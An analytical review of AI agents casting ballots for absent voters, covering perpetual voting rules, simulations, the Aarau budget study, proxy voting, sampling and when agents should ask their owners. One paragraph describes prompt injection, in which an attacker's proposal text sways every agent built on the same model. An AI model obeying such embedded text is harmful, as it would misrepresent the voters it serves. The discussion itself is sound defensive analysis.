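Each simulation had 20 voters, 14 in a majority and six in a minority, the same split Lackner had used. In each of 50 rounds, they chose among five new options with random scores between 0 and 1 on five features. Each voter's feature weights were an even mix of a set typical of their group and a random set, so the two groups differed but could overlap. Every voter had the same chance of missing any given vote. Shah and colleagues ran 100 simulations and compared full turnout, partial turnout with empty ballots, and partial turnout with artificial delegates.

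Shah and colleagues say that an approval threshold of 0.05 leads to ballots with about two approvals, which cannot be right. An option's utility is a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1. For a voter who cares about only one feature, 95% of options exceed 0.05, and the share is even higher for a voter who cares about several, since an option must score badly on all of them to fall below the threshold. Voters would therefore approve at least 4.75 of the five options on average. A threshold of about 0.55 would give two approvals.

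Shah and colleagues have not revised the preprint since posting it on 26 June 2025. The mistake is probably in the text, not the simulation. If the simulation had used a threshold of 0.05, about 99.9% of rounds would have included an option that scored above the threshold on every feature, and practically all voters would have approved that option. Long dry spells would then have been rare, and the four rules would have given similar results.

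### Results by rule

The table compares the two kinds of partial turnout with full turnout.

| Rule | Empty ballots | Artificial delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Approval Voting | Sometimes fairer | Similar quota compliance |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Longer dry spells, but more equal influence | Similar quota compliance |
| Perpetual Consensus | Longer dry spells and less equal influence | Slightly lower quota compliance |
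| Perpetual Quota | Longer dry spells and less equal influence | Slightly lower quota compliance |

Perpetual Phragmén handled absence best among the three rules that use past results, but it typically distributed influence much less equally than the other two to begin with. Voters seldom fell below their quota under this rule and often exceeded it.

Approval Voting became fairer in some cases because the minority could win when enough of the majority was absent. If all 14 majority members wanted one option and all six minority members another, the minority would outnumber the majority in about 2% of rounds at 50% absence and 15% at 90%. As absence approaches 100%, most rounds with any votes have a single voter, who belongs to the minority 30% of the time. Absence then works like a lottery that gives each group its fair share on average. This doesn't make absence desirable, since Lackner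 found that choosing by lottery performed worse than most perpetual rules over 20 rounds.

With artificial delegates, dry spells and inequality of influence rose only slightly above their levels under full turnout. The paper describes them as "significantly better than those obtained with full turnout", but this must be a slip for "partial turnout", because lower values are better on both measures and the same passage reports that the averages increased a little. The paper's introduction also describes results with agents as typically not significantly different from those with full participation. With 100 simulations, the tests could still have missed small differences.

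The evidence that agents also improve quota compliance is weaker. Shah and colleagues report that partial turnout alone had little effect on compliance, and that agents slightly reduced it for two of the four rules compared with full turnout. They suggest that partial turnout did little harm because members of both groups were equally likely to be absent.

The harm from empty ballots may also come partly from how dry spells are scored. Shah and colleagues don't make clear whether a missed vote counts towards a dry spell. If it does, a voter who misses 90% of votes would have a longest dry spell of about 20 rounds on average, even if they would have approved every winner. Agents would shorten it just by filling in the ballots, without improving any decision for that voter.

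### What changes as absence rises

Shah and colleagues then varied the chance that a voter would miss a vote, for the three rules that use past results. With empty ballots, fairness fell quickly as absence increased, especially under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota. With agents, fairness stayed fairly stable until absence passed 50% and then declined. As absence approached 100%, voters gave their agents too little feedback to learn from.

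As absence rises, agents cast more of the ballots and each has fewer real ones to learn from. The 50% mark is therefore specific to this set-up and should not be used as a general safety limit. A voter who is absent 50% of the time leaves an agent about 25 real ballots over 50 rounds. A voter who is absent 95% of the time would leave as many over 500 rounds, so fairness might hold up at higher absence rates in a longer series. It might also decline sooner, because agents would cast 19 of every 20 ballots and their mistakes would affect the result more. Most DAOs are already far above 50% absence, and their members' voting records are usually short.

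Other changes to the simulation had more modest effects on the agents:

- With more options to choose from, fairness improved, and agents stayed close to full turnout while the gap in influence under empty ballots widened.
- With more voters, fairness fell overall, but the gap between agents and full turnout narrowed. Shah and colleagues suggest that absence is spread more evenly in a larger group.
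- Noisier voters made every method less fair, because members of the same group agreed less often.
- Smaller minorities waited longer for a result they approved, even when the Gini coefficient hardly changed.
- Very similar and very mixed voters within each group both led to fairer results than something in between. When each group was united, a rule could satisfy both by alternating between them.

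Shah and colleagues also checked whether agents changed the results, using the overlap measure from the first section, which counts a match with either the full-turnout winner or the winner with empty ballots. Overlap fell as absence increased and rose with the number of rounds, as expected if agents learn from ballots. But the measure rewards agents that never change the result, and it makes chance agreement likely. With five options, a winner picked at random matches one of the two reference winners 40% of the time when they differ. The rounds where they differ matter most, because they are the only ones in which the absent voters' ballots would change the winner. Reporting agreement with the full-turnout winner in those rounds alone would be much more informative.

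### How much of the benefit comes from learning

The simulation lacks a comparison with agents that learn nothing. Any non-empty ballot reduces some of the distortion from empty ones. Under Perpetual Consensus, for example, an agent that approved two options at random would sometimes approve the winner. Its voter would then bear a share of the weight deducted from the winner's supporters, so the voter's weight would grow more slowly. This effect could account for some of the improvement that Shah and colleagues found. A test with random agents, or with agents that give every feature equal weight, would show how much. It would also help to interpret the decline at high absence, where the learning agents should increasingly resemble agents that have learned nothing.

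The simulated voters' preferences were also unusually easy to learn. Voters chose by adding up weighted feature scores, as the agents' model assumed, and the agents had data on every feature that mattered. Voters made few mistakes and never changed their minds. The options varied at random on every feature, so the votes regularly involved informative trade-offs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people influence each other and that a linear model simplifies how they decide. The simulation is a good test of how agents cope with short voting records when other conditions are favorable. If agents struggle above 50% absence under these conditions, they will probably struggle with real voters too, perhaps at lower rates of absence.

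The assumption that everyone is equally likely to be absent probably matters most. Suppose that minority members miss 80% of votes and majority members 20%. On average, the minority casts 1.2 of the 12.4 ballots in a round, or about 10%, although it makes up 30% of the electorate. Over 50 rounds, each minority member's agent has about ten ballots to learn from, compared with 40 for each majority member's agent. The minority therefore relies more on its agents, even though they are less accurate. Even with equal absence rates, agents could be inaccurate if data are missing not at random, because the votes people skip would differ from the ones they cast.

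### Guarantees for groups when members are missing

Most theory on perpetual voting still takes the ballots as given. Lackner left open how to adjust weights for people who abstain or join late, and expected that each rule might need its own answer. Meir, of the Technion in Israel, complains more broadly that nearly all research on voting assumes everyone affected votes, when abstention is the norm. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) does allow empty ballots in its definitions, and treats elections where everyone approves something each round as a special case.

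Empty ballots can nearly eliminate the guarantees that groups have under these theories. Chandak and colleagues prove that if a group makes up a share α of voters and agrees on an option in a share β of rounds, Perpetual Phragmén will choose something that at least one member approves in about α × β of all rounds. A minority of six out of 20 that always agrees is therefore entitled to 15 of 50 decisions. But a group agrees in a round only if all its members approve the same option, and an absent member with an empty ballot approves nothing. If each of the six independently misses half the votes, all of them are present in only one round in 64. Smaller subgroups are fully present more often, but they make up a smaller share of voters, so the guarantee usually falls to a single decision.

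Agents could restore most of it. If each agent included the group's shared option 90% of the time, all six ballots would contain that option in about 74% of rounds, and the group would be entitled to about 11 decisions. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee that a computer can satisfy and check efficiently, but that guarantee also depends on what members approve.

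Absence can also hurt a voter under rules that let people save up influence. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget for the whole series of votes and charges the supporters of each winner. Chandak and colleagues describe three voters and six rounds, in which the first voter wants option a for three rounds and then submits empty ballots, while the other two always want b. The pair split the price of b, so each pays less than the first voter would for a, and b wins the first four rounds. This uses up the pair's budgets. The first voter still has budget left but approves nothing, so b wins the last two rounds as well. If an agent had kept voting for a on the first voter's behalf, that voter could have afforded to win the last two rounds, a third of the decisions.

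### Learned models that vote in sequence

Chandak and colleagues had already let learned models vote in sequence, without any human voters. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each respondent had compared only 13 pairs of outcomes, too few to model one person accurately, so they pooled the answers by country and trained one model for each of 197 countries with more than 100 responses.

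These models voted in 100 rounds with 100 options each, which the researchers chose to produce disagreement. Each model approved the option it predicted its country would like best. The researchers also trained a single combined model on 100 responses from each country and let it decide alone. Despite the equal amounts of data, it behaved much like a majority vote rather than blending the countries' views proportionally, and it chose the same option as Approval Voting in 84% of rounds. The five proportional rules tested, which included Perpetual Phragmén, Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, spread satisfaction much more equally and left the less satisfied countries better off.

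This is useful evidence that how a system combines learned preferences matters, as well as how well it learns them. It provides little evidence about whether the models were right, because the researchers measured satisfaction by the models' own predictions. They describe the experiment as small and say it does not show that such models are ready to make real decisions. Baharav and colleagues have since worked on a simpler alternative, a single scoring rule for all decisions that still gives groups proportional influence.

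Pooling by country also hides disagreement within each country. If a combined model of the world favours the majority view, a combined model of one country probably favours that country's majority over its minorities. A proportional rule can't correct for this, because each country has only one ballot.

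## Collective decisions when most ballots are predicted

Wrong ballots can still elect the right winner if the mistakes cancel out, as in the earlier example with three voters. This depends more on whose ballots the agents get wrong than on how many.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose a town votes between A and B, 52% of residents favour A, and agents cast every ballot with 70% accuracy. If the agents are equally accurate for both camps, A gets 70% of its supporters' votes and 30% of its opponents'. A's expected share is 0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.3, or 50.8%. Equal error rates shrink the expected lead but can't reverse it unless accuracy falls below 50%. With 1,000 residents, A's total typically varies by about 14 votes around 508, so A wins about 71% of the time. With 100,000 residents, it varies by about 145 around 50,800, and A almost always wins.

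Suppose the agents misread 35% of A's supporters and 25% of B's. Average accuracy is still about 70%, but A loses 18.2% of all ballots to mistakes and gains only 12%. Its expected share falls from 52% to 45.8%, and a larger electorate makes its defeat more certain. A much smaller difference in error rates would also put A behind. If the agents misread 31% of A's supporters and 29% of B's, A's expected share is 49.8%.

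Errors can also be even on average but shared in any particular vote, for example because all the agents use the same language model and it misunderstands a proposal. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the mistakes of n agents average out only as well as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.01, this number never exceeds 100, however large the town.

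| Errors | A's expected share | Chance that A wins, 1,000 residents | Chance that A wins, 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in both camps, independent | 50.8% | 71% | almost 100% |
| 30% in both camps, correlation 0.01 | 50.8% | 57% | 57% |
| 35% of A's supporters, 25% of B's | 45.8% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

All three rows have the same average accuracy, so a town can't tell from that figure alone which row it is in. Uneven errors are common in practice. For instance, all the models trained on Brazilian policy choices predicted people on the left better than conservatives.

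The damage also depends on how many people are absent. If absent residents have the same views as everyone else, the agents in the last row reverse the result once they cast about a third of the ballots. If only 20% of residents were absent, the same agents probably wouldn't reverse it.

Agents that always pick the likelier option, like those in the cycle-lane example, leave the minority's preferences out of the predicted ballots entirely. This matters little in a single yes-or-no vote, but it matters a lot when a town is dividing a budget and wants minorities to get a fair share.

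### Simulated voters in the United States and Aarau

In *Generative AI voting*, Srijoni Majumdar, Edith Elkind and Evangelos Pournaras tested how much such errors change the results of real votes. They had language models simulate more than 50,000 voters and compared the results in 363 scenarios, each combining a vote, a model, a ballot format, a counting rule and a set of facts about the voters.

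The researchers used the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with voters taken from a national survey. They also used a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents decided how to spend CHF 50,000. The Aarau data came from the real vote, on 33 projects, and an earlier survey that asked residents to choose among five hypothetical projects.

The models received a profile of each voter, with details such as age, education and political views, but no past ballots. The fullest Aarau profiles also listed which kinds of project the person considered important. The test therefore resembles predicting the vote of someone who has never voted but has filled in a detailed questionnaire.

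Majumdar and colleagues scored each simulated ballot by taking pairs of projects where the person preferred one to the other and checking whether the ballot showed the same preference.

| Vote | Options | Average individual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, real vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The US profiles included party and ideology, which probably explain much of the 84.5%. The Aarau figures are harder to interpret because chance agreement on this measure is low. If a person supports three of 33 projects and an agent picks three at random, the agent matches about 8.5% of the person's preferences. With two choices out of five, it matches 30%. If the scores are shares of each person's own preferences, as the description suggests, the models did no better in Aarau than random picking would have. A comparison with random ballots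 would show whether this is true.

A small neural network trained on the same facts did slightly better than the language models. Removing people's project preferences from the profiles reduced consistency the most, by 18.1%, while removing their political interests reduced it by 3.5%. As in HABERMOLT, relevant information helped more than general background.

The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may infer preferences from a profile more accurately, but no model can recover a preference if the profile contains no evidence of it. Within the study, GPT-4o mini reproduced individual ballots best, but it improved on GPT-3.5's consistency by less than 5%.

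### Why the counting rule matters

In Aarau, the predicted overall results were much closer to the real ones than the predicted individual ballots were. Majumdar and colleagues compared the "utilitarian greedy" rule with two proportional rules, the Method of Equal Shares and a version of Phragmén's rule. The greedy rule, which most cities use, funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal share of the town's money and charges each winning project to its supporters' shares. Collective consistency, which compares winners with losers in the same pairwise way, averaged 69.9% under the two proportional rules, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

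Project costs explain much of this stability. In Aarau, 1,703 voters shared CHF 50,000, or about CHF 29 each. In the basic form of equal shares, 28 supporters could pay for the CHF 800 public herb garden, while the CHF 25,000 water playground needed at least 852 supporters, each spending their whole share. A cheap project can therefore keep winning under many different sets of ballots. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) describes how a popular but expensive project can lose to several cheaper ones that together satisfy more people.

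The greedy rule is more fragile than equal shares because it funds fewer, larger projects. When Li and Pournaras recounted the Aarau vote, equal shares funded 17 projects. The greedy rule funded only seven or eight, so a small change in the ballots could redirect much of the budget.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that equal shares looks more stable than it is because it selects more winners. When they counted only as many of its winners as the greedy rule had, its advantage over the greedy rule fell from 31.6% to 22.8%. In another test, they removed voters at random without replacing them. Equal shares kept about 83% of its winners even with 80% of voters gone, but its advantage was again much smaller once they matched the number of winners.

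This resilience reflects the rule more than the agents' accuracy. If cheap projects win under almost any ballots, even agents that predict votes poorly will reproduce most of the result. That makes equal shares a sensible precaution for a town that uses predicted ballots, but it also makes a matching result weak evidence that the agents represented the voters.

### Recovering results lost to abstention

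The study also tested agents for the kinds of people who are most likely to abstain. Majumdar and colleagues used the survey answers of 252 Aarau voters, collected before and after the vote, to identify those with low digital skills, low engagement or low trust in institutions. Some people belonged to more than one group. In the main text, these groups make up 36.1%, 48.3% and 27.4% of the population. In the supplement, they are 115, 126 and 106 of the 252 voters, which is 46%, 50% and 42%.

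The researchers removed some or all of a group's ballots, recounted the vote, and then counted it again with simulated ballots in their place. They measured how much of the lost consistency came back:

recovery = (consistency with agents − consistency without) / (1 − consistency without)

If abstention reduced consistency to 80% and agents raised it to 90%, for example, the recovery would be 50%.

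Agents recovered more when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced the same number of voters chosen at random. Under equal shares, the difference was up to 50% for people with low engagement, about 40% for those with low digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. This is probably because random absence removes support from all projects about equally, while the absence of a distinctive group hurts the projects it likes. Agents for likely abstainers mostly brought back projects that had wrongly lost, while agents for random voters more often removed projects that had wrongly won.

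However, everyone in these groups had voted and filled in two questionnaires, and a real abstainer may have done neither. The low-trust group is also odd because it was defined partly by how satisfied people were with the result of the vote. The findings suggest that agents can help when absent people have said what kinds of project they want, but they provide little evidence about people known only from a few old ballots.

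In the survey with five projects, for example, equal shares gave the same result with or without the likely abstainers, so predicting their ballots could not bring the result closer to the one with everyone included.

### When nobody votes

Agents that start from the same prior and know nothing else about their owners cast identical ballots for everyone who has never voted. If nobody in a town has ever voted, the result is unanimous whatever the town's size, and whoever chose the prior in effect decides it.

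This person can gain control before absence reaches 100%. If the absence rate is about 98.6% or higher, a majority of residents will still never have voted after 50 votes, so their identical agents can outvote everyone else.

Demographic details make the ballots less uniform. Agents for young parents might vote one way and agents for pensioners another. The result is then like an opinion poll without respondents, where each group's opinion is guessed and weighted by the group's real size. The outcome still depends on who chose the model and the details to include.

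In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), researchers gave a language model a written profile of a voter and asked it to vote on a policy proposal, either as a delegate, who follows the voter's own wishes, or as a trustee, who serves the voter's long-term interests. The two instructions sometimes produced different votes for the same profile.

The AI models' choices in *Generative AI voting* also changed with the ballot format. People's choices were 97.1% consistent across formats, compared with only 74.3% for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3 8B supported two more projects on average when the list kept its original order than when the researchers sorted it by cost or number. Majumdar and colleagues leave open who should choose the data behind such agents, and whether it should include expert opinion as well as what voters provide about themselves.

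Outsiders could also exploit identical agents. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to manipulate a language model that reads it. In the thesis, attackers target systems that draft consensus statements and try to amplify some opinions or suppress others. Someone writing a proposal could attack artificial delegates in a similar way, and wording that swayed one agent would probably sway every agent that used the same model.

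Designers could avoid a common prior by having uninformed agents vote at random, but those random votes can outweigh the votes of residents who take part. Suppose ten of 1,000 residents vote, all for A, and the other 990 agents toss a coin. A wins only about 62% of the time. If those agents cast empty ballots instead, the ten residents decide for everyone. None of these defaults is neutral, so the town should at least choose its default openly and in advance.

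### Human delegates with incomplete information

Absent voters could give their votes to people instead of software. In *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting*, Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) studied the best outcome delegates can achieve when voters have an opinion on only some of the proposals. In their model, delegates publish how they would vote on every proposal. Each voter delegates to someone who agrees with them on enough of the proposals the voter has looked at, or votes directly if there is no such delegate. The most popular proposal wins.

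Amanatidis and colleagues assume that the delegates know every voter's full preferences, including preferences the voters have not yet worked out, and want only to elect the proposal with the most true support. Even so, a single delegate can fail badly if voters demand more than 50% agreement.

In their example, everyone would approve of a certain park, but nobody has looked at the plans. Anna and Ben have looked at two other proposals, a library and a fountain. Anna approves of both, and Ben approves only of the library. Other pairs of voters are in the same position with other proposals. The delegate can't fully agree with both Anna and Ben, so at most one of them delegates. To get either of them to delegate, the delegate must support the library. The other then votes for the library directly, which puts it one vote ahead of the park. Whatever the delegate does, the winner has the true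 support of only two people.

If voters require agreement on only half of the proposals they know, two delegates are always enough to elect the best one. For example, when everyone knows the same proposals and nobody has looked at the best one, one delegate can support every proposal and the other can support only the best. Every voter then agrees with one of the delegates on at least half of the proposals they know. Voters who require more agreement need more delegates, and the number that guarantees success can double with each step up in the required agreement.

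Amanatidis and colleagues also ran experiments with film ratings, after estimating the missing ones. Delegates attracted voters more easily when fewer of the voters' opinions were known, and the results were better. Artificial delegates, by contrast, do worse with shorter records. The difference comes from the assumption that the human delegates already know everything.

Li and Pournaras simulated delegation without that knowledge among 222 Aarau voters who had answered detailed surveys. The half with the lowest estimated expertise abstained or delegated to the top 10%, usually to someone of similar age, district and politics. The table shows how often the result under equal shares ranked two projects in the same order as with full turnout.

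| What happens to the absent half's votes | Agreement with full turnout |
|---|---|
| Nobody casts them | 84.7% |
| Delegates vote as they themselves prefer | 82.5% |
| Delegates cast the median ballot of the people they represent | 85.0% |
| Delegates hold an election among the people they represent | 86.2% |
| Delegates cast the average ballot of the people they represent | 90.8% |

Delegates who voted by their own preferences did slightly worse than having no delegates. The absent half of voters was younger, with an average age of 43, and had given 64% of the points that a free clothes exchange and a boule court received. Both projects lost their funding when these voters stayed away. The older delegates cared little for either project, and their votes rarely restored the funding. With average ballots, both projects won every time.

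But to cast an average ballot, delegates have to know what their delegators want, which is the same problem that artificial delegates face. Li and Pournaras assume that delegates know this, although in their own system delegates don't learn who delegated to them until voting is over. The gain also did not carry over to the greedy rule in Aarau, where every form of delegation they tested did worse than abstention.

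Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2021), in *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences*, consider the opposite problem, in which delegators don't know what their delegates want. The delegators can't tell delegates apart, so they in effect choose at random. Gersbach and colleagues prove that if voters' preferences are independent of each other, such delegation always gives the side likely to be in the majority a lower chance of winning than if the delegators had abstained.

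If three voters each favour A with probability 0.6, A wins 64.8% of the time without delegation. If two other people each delegate to one of the three at random, they have a one-in-three chance of picking the same person, who can then decide the vote alone. (The published example mistakenly gives this chance as one in nine.) A's overall chance of winning falls to 63.2%.

The effect is small and fades when absence is very high. With about 20 voters, A wins 81.4% of the time without delegation, 79.1% with ten delegators and 80.9% with 300. When 300 people delegate at random, their votes spread fairly evenly across the 20 voters, who decide much as they would have anyway. Random delegation adds votes but no information about the people who are absent. An artificial delegate that copied a randomly chosen voter would have the same weakness.

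### Asking a random sample

A town that mainly wants the right collective decision could ask a random sample of residents. If it draws 400 people by lot and they all answer, the standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample and the whole town, is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points

The accuracy of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the town. If 52% of residents favour A, a sample of 400 puts A ahead about 79% of the time, and a sample of 2,400 about 97.5% of the time. Agents that predict ballots with 70% accuracy do better than 400 real answers once the town has more than about 2,100 residents, provided their errors are independent and equally likely for supporters of either option. The town can't tell from predicted ballots alone whether the errors are equally likely on both sides, but it can work out the sample's margin of error from how it drew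 the sample.

A random sample can also be more informative than a much larger group of volunteers. In Aarau, 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible residents voted, or about 12%. By Meng's formula, if the correlation between voting and opinion were only 0.05, those votes would be as informative on an evenly split question as the votes of 54 residents chosen at random.

The main difficulty is getting people to answer. When the Aarau council invited all residents to a survey before the vote, about 3,600 responded, roughly a quarter of those eligible. If only a quarter of a random sample responds, the respondents have again selected themselves. A small sample at least makes it affordable to visit people at home, call them several times or pay them.

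A town can also check its agents by comparing the predicted ballots of the 400 people in the sample with their real answers. This should reveal whether the agents misread A's supporters more often than B's. The town can then combine the sample with the predicted ballots. With the best possible weighting, this reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to only about 2.3 if the agents are 70% accurate, and to 1.5 if they are 90% accurate.

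### Representing many opinions with partial ballots

A sample is harder to use when there are hundreds of options and the aim is to represent different groups fairly. In a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, but each voted on only about 11. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) asked how many partial ballots a platform needs to choose a small, representative set of comments.

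Choosing the most popular comments can leave out a large minority even when ballots are complete. If 51% of people agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, the whole selection comes from the first set. Halpern and colleagues use a standard called justified representation. When a platform selects k comments based on n voters' ballots, every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same comment must include at least one person who approves a selected comment.

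A platform can't meet this standard with approval totals alone. Suppose it selects two of three comments, and half of the voters approve only comment 1 while the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. All three have 50% approval, but the selection must include comment 1 because half of the voters approve nothing else. To discover this, the platform has to ask individual voters about two of the three comments each and see which comments the same people approve.

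If the platform fixes all its questions in advance, it has to cover a huge number of such combinations. With m comments, the number of ballots needed can grow at least as fast as m to the power 11. If the platform instead adapts by showing each new participant the comments that look promising so far, the number grows only slightly faster than m.

The adaptive method's guarantee is still far from practical. With 197 comments, five winners, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 4.3 billion participants in the worst case, though real discussions needed far fewer. In tests based on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 voters each, an improved version of the method met a slightly stronger standard in 83% of cases and came reasonably close in the rest. Choosing the most popular comments failed to meet this standard in 38% of cases, even though it had everyone's votes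 on every comment.

These tests may be somewhat too favourable, because Halpern and colleagues had to fill in the missing Polis votes by matrix factorisation before they could measure success. That may have made opinions look more orderly than they were. Their method does not fill in votes, and they think one that did would be unlikely to have guarantees of this kind. Their theory also assumes that participants arrive at random, but volunteers do not.

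Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, found that wrong answers can be a much bigger problem than missing ones. They studied how to select options so that as many voters as possible approve at least one. If some answers are missing but the rest are correct, the number of answers an adaptive method needs is roughly proportional to the number of options. If even a small share of answers are wrong, it needs roughly as many as asking every voter about every option. Again, results on real data were better than the worst case. The worst case is still a reason to prefer a modest number of real answers to a complete set of predicted ones, particularly when agents make mistakes as often as those tested so far.

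### What a sample cannot do for one person

In a town of 100,000, Anna has a 0.4% chance of being among 400 residents drawn by lot. If she isn't drawn, the town learns about her only through people in the sample who resemble her. A group that makes up 1% of the town will have about four members in the sample, and an estimate based on four people has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points.

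Voting rules that compensate people for past defeats also can't work with a sample, because they need a ballot from every person in every round. With a sample, Anna has no predicted ballot to inspect or correct, and nobody has to explain to her why she lost.

A sample that includes people who rarely vote can still improve the prior of Anna's agent. But until she tells the agent something about herself, it will cast the same ballot for her as for anyone else with the same details.

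## Asking voters questions and getting their corrections

An agent that can ask Anna questions can learn her preferences before she next votes. In active elicitation, the agent picks the question whose answer would most reduce the mistakes it expects to make in coming votes. It interrupts her only when those mistakes would do more harm than the interruption.

### Choosing the question

In the earlier two-feature model, w is the weight Anna gives to cost-effectiveness and 1 − w is the weight she gives to feasibility. Suppose that, given her past ballots, w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and that she will miss the next three votes.

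| Vote | She prefers the first option if | Agent's chance of error without asking | Expected mistakes in all three votes if it asks about this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses or a footbridge | w is above 0.35 | 37.5% | 0.375 |
| A market hall or street lights | w is above 0.40 | 50% | 0.25 |
| A skate park or trees | w is above 0.45 | 37.5% | 0.375 |

If the agent asks nothing, it votes for the more likely option each time and makes 1.25 mistakes on average. The best single question is about the market hall. If Anna prefers it, w is above 0.40, so she also wants the buses. Only the skate park remains in doubt, with a 25% chance of error. If she prefers street lights, she also wants trees, and only the buses remain in doubt, again with a 25% chance of error. A question that everyone answers the same way would leave the expected number of mistakes at 1.25.

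Comparisons like these can't reveal a feature missing from the model, such as how near a project is to Anna's home. If the agent asks her what mattered to her in the last vote, she might mention it right away.

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a test of open interviews in a class that Hall taught at Stanford with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. Thirty students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. Each student then talked to an AI interviewer about how they make such decisions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, voted on the same proposals with the student's interview answers in its prompt. On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes.

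Two students' agents matched all ten. One of these students noticed after about twenty questions that the interviewer kept to subjects from her opening statement. She asked it for ten questions she was likely to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and health care. The other student told the interviewer to challenge his answers and to summarise what it was learning from them.

The evidence for these two strategies is thin, though both sound sensible. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more agents would get perfect scores by luck in about 3% of classes. Some students' views may also have been easier to predict than others'. An agent that always voted with the majority of the class might have done better than 62%.

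Another student stopped after ten questions and asked what the agent had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they hadn't discussed. The agent replied that he wanted transparency more than restrictions. He agreed, though he had never said so. A question like this lets people correct an agent before it votes.

### When a question is worth Anna's time

The agent should ask when

chance of error × stakes > cost of Anna's attention

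Suppose Anna would give up ten minutes to prevent one wrong ballot, and answering a question takes her two minutes. The agent has a 50% chance of voting wrongly on the market hall, so the expected loss on that vote alone is five minutes, and the agent should ask. Her answer also helps with the other votes. Across all of them, it prevents one mistake on average, which is worth ten minutes to her.

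After that, the one vote still in doubt has a 25% chance of error, or an expected loss of 2.5 minutes. A second question is barely worth asking under the simple rule, which assumes that Anna's answer removes all the doubt. If she would answer differently on another day 10% of the time, the question saves only (0.25 − 0.10) × 10, or 1.5 minutes, and the agent should not ask it.

Li and Pournaras relate delegation to learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a model learns when to predict and when to hand a decision to a human expert. Deferring helps only if the expert does better on the cases handed over, and Anna may know no more about the market hall than her agent does. She might have to read for twenty minutes before she could give a useful answer, and by the figures above, the vote isn't worth that much of her time.

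The stakes are harder to set than the chance of error. In a town of 10,000, one ballot hardly ever decides the result, so an agent that considered only the result would never ask questions. If every agent reasoned this way, nobody would correct the errors the agents shared. A town could avoid this by treating an accurate ballot as valuable in itself, or by including the value of what Anna's answer teaches the agents of people like her.

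The agent also has to learn which issues Anna cares about. In a later session of the Stanford class, the agents could buy and sell votes for tokens, and one switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most. The owner suspected she had taught it her positions but not how strongly she held them.

### Calibration and blank ballots

To decide when to ask, the agent must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the ballots it is 90% sure of are right. Suppose a wrong ballot is as bad for the voter as losing ten minutes, and the agent thinks it has a 5% chance of error when the true figure is 30%. It expects a loss of half a minute, so it won't ask a question that takes longer than that, although the real expected loss is three minutes. Agents that have seen only a few of a voter's ballots are prone to this mistake, because estimates from so little data tend to be too extreme.

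Language models need the same check. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. A designer can test whether a model's confidence is justified by holding back some of people's answers and comparing them with its predictions. Anna's five ballots are too few to test the model on her alone, so the designer has to pool answers from many people. But an agent that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about people with unusual views.

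If Anna doesn't answer in time, the agent can vote on its best guess or leave her ballot blank. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, and suppose a wrong ballot in her name does r times as much harm as a right one does good. Voting beats a blank ballot when p − r(1 − p) is above zero, which means

p > r / (1 + r)

If a wrong ballot does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should vote whenever it is more than 50% sure of the voter's preference. If a wrong ballot does three times as much harm, the agent needs to be more than 75% sure.

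A high threshold also helps when many agents make the same guess. Suppose 900 residents are absent and each agent estimates a 55% chance that its owner would vote yes. If all the agents vote yes, they give the yes side a lead of 900 votes, while the residents themselves would have given it a lead of only about 90. With a 75% threshold, the agents would leave all 900 ballots blank.

Blank ballots also have drawbacks. Some voting rules treat them as losses to be made up later, and agents will leave the most blanks for the people they have the least information about. Anna could avoid blanks by leaving a fallback ballot, like those Li and Pournaras propose for human delegation, for votes where her agent's prediction is too uncertain.

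### Buterin's personal voting agents

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of Ethereum, proposed giving every DAO member a voting agent. It would infer its owner's preferences from their writing, their conversations and what they told it directly. It would handle routine votes alone, but if it was unsure how its owner would vote on an important matter, it would ask them and give them the background needed to answer.

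*Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports that Buterin wanted to stop members from handing their votes to large token holders. DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and few people have the time or expertise for even one. Under his proposal, cryptographic proofs would let members show they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet address or their choice, which would make bribery and coercion harder. Agents could study confidential material, such as job applications, inside a secure system. They could also bet on which proposals would pass, with payouts that reward useful proposals over spam.

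One weakness is that most members of DAO forums have posted only once or twice, so the agent would have to rely on private messages or ask many questions at the start. Secret ballots would also make mistakes harder to find, because only owners could compare their agents' votes with their own views.

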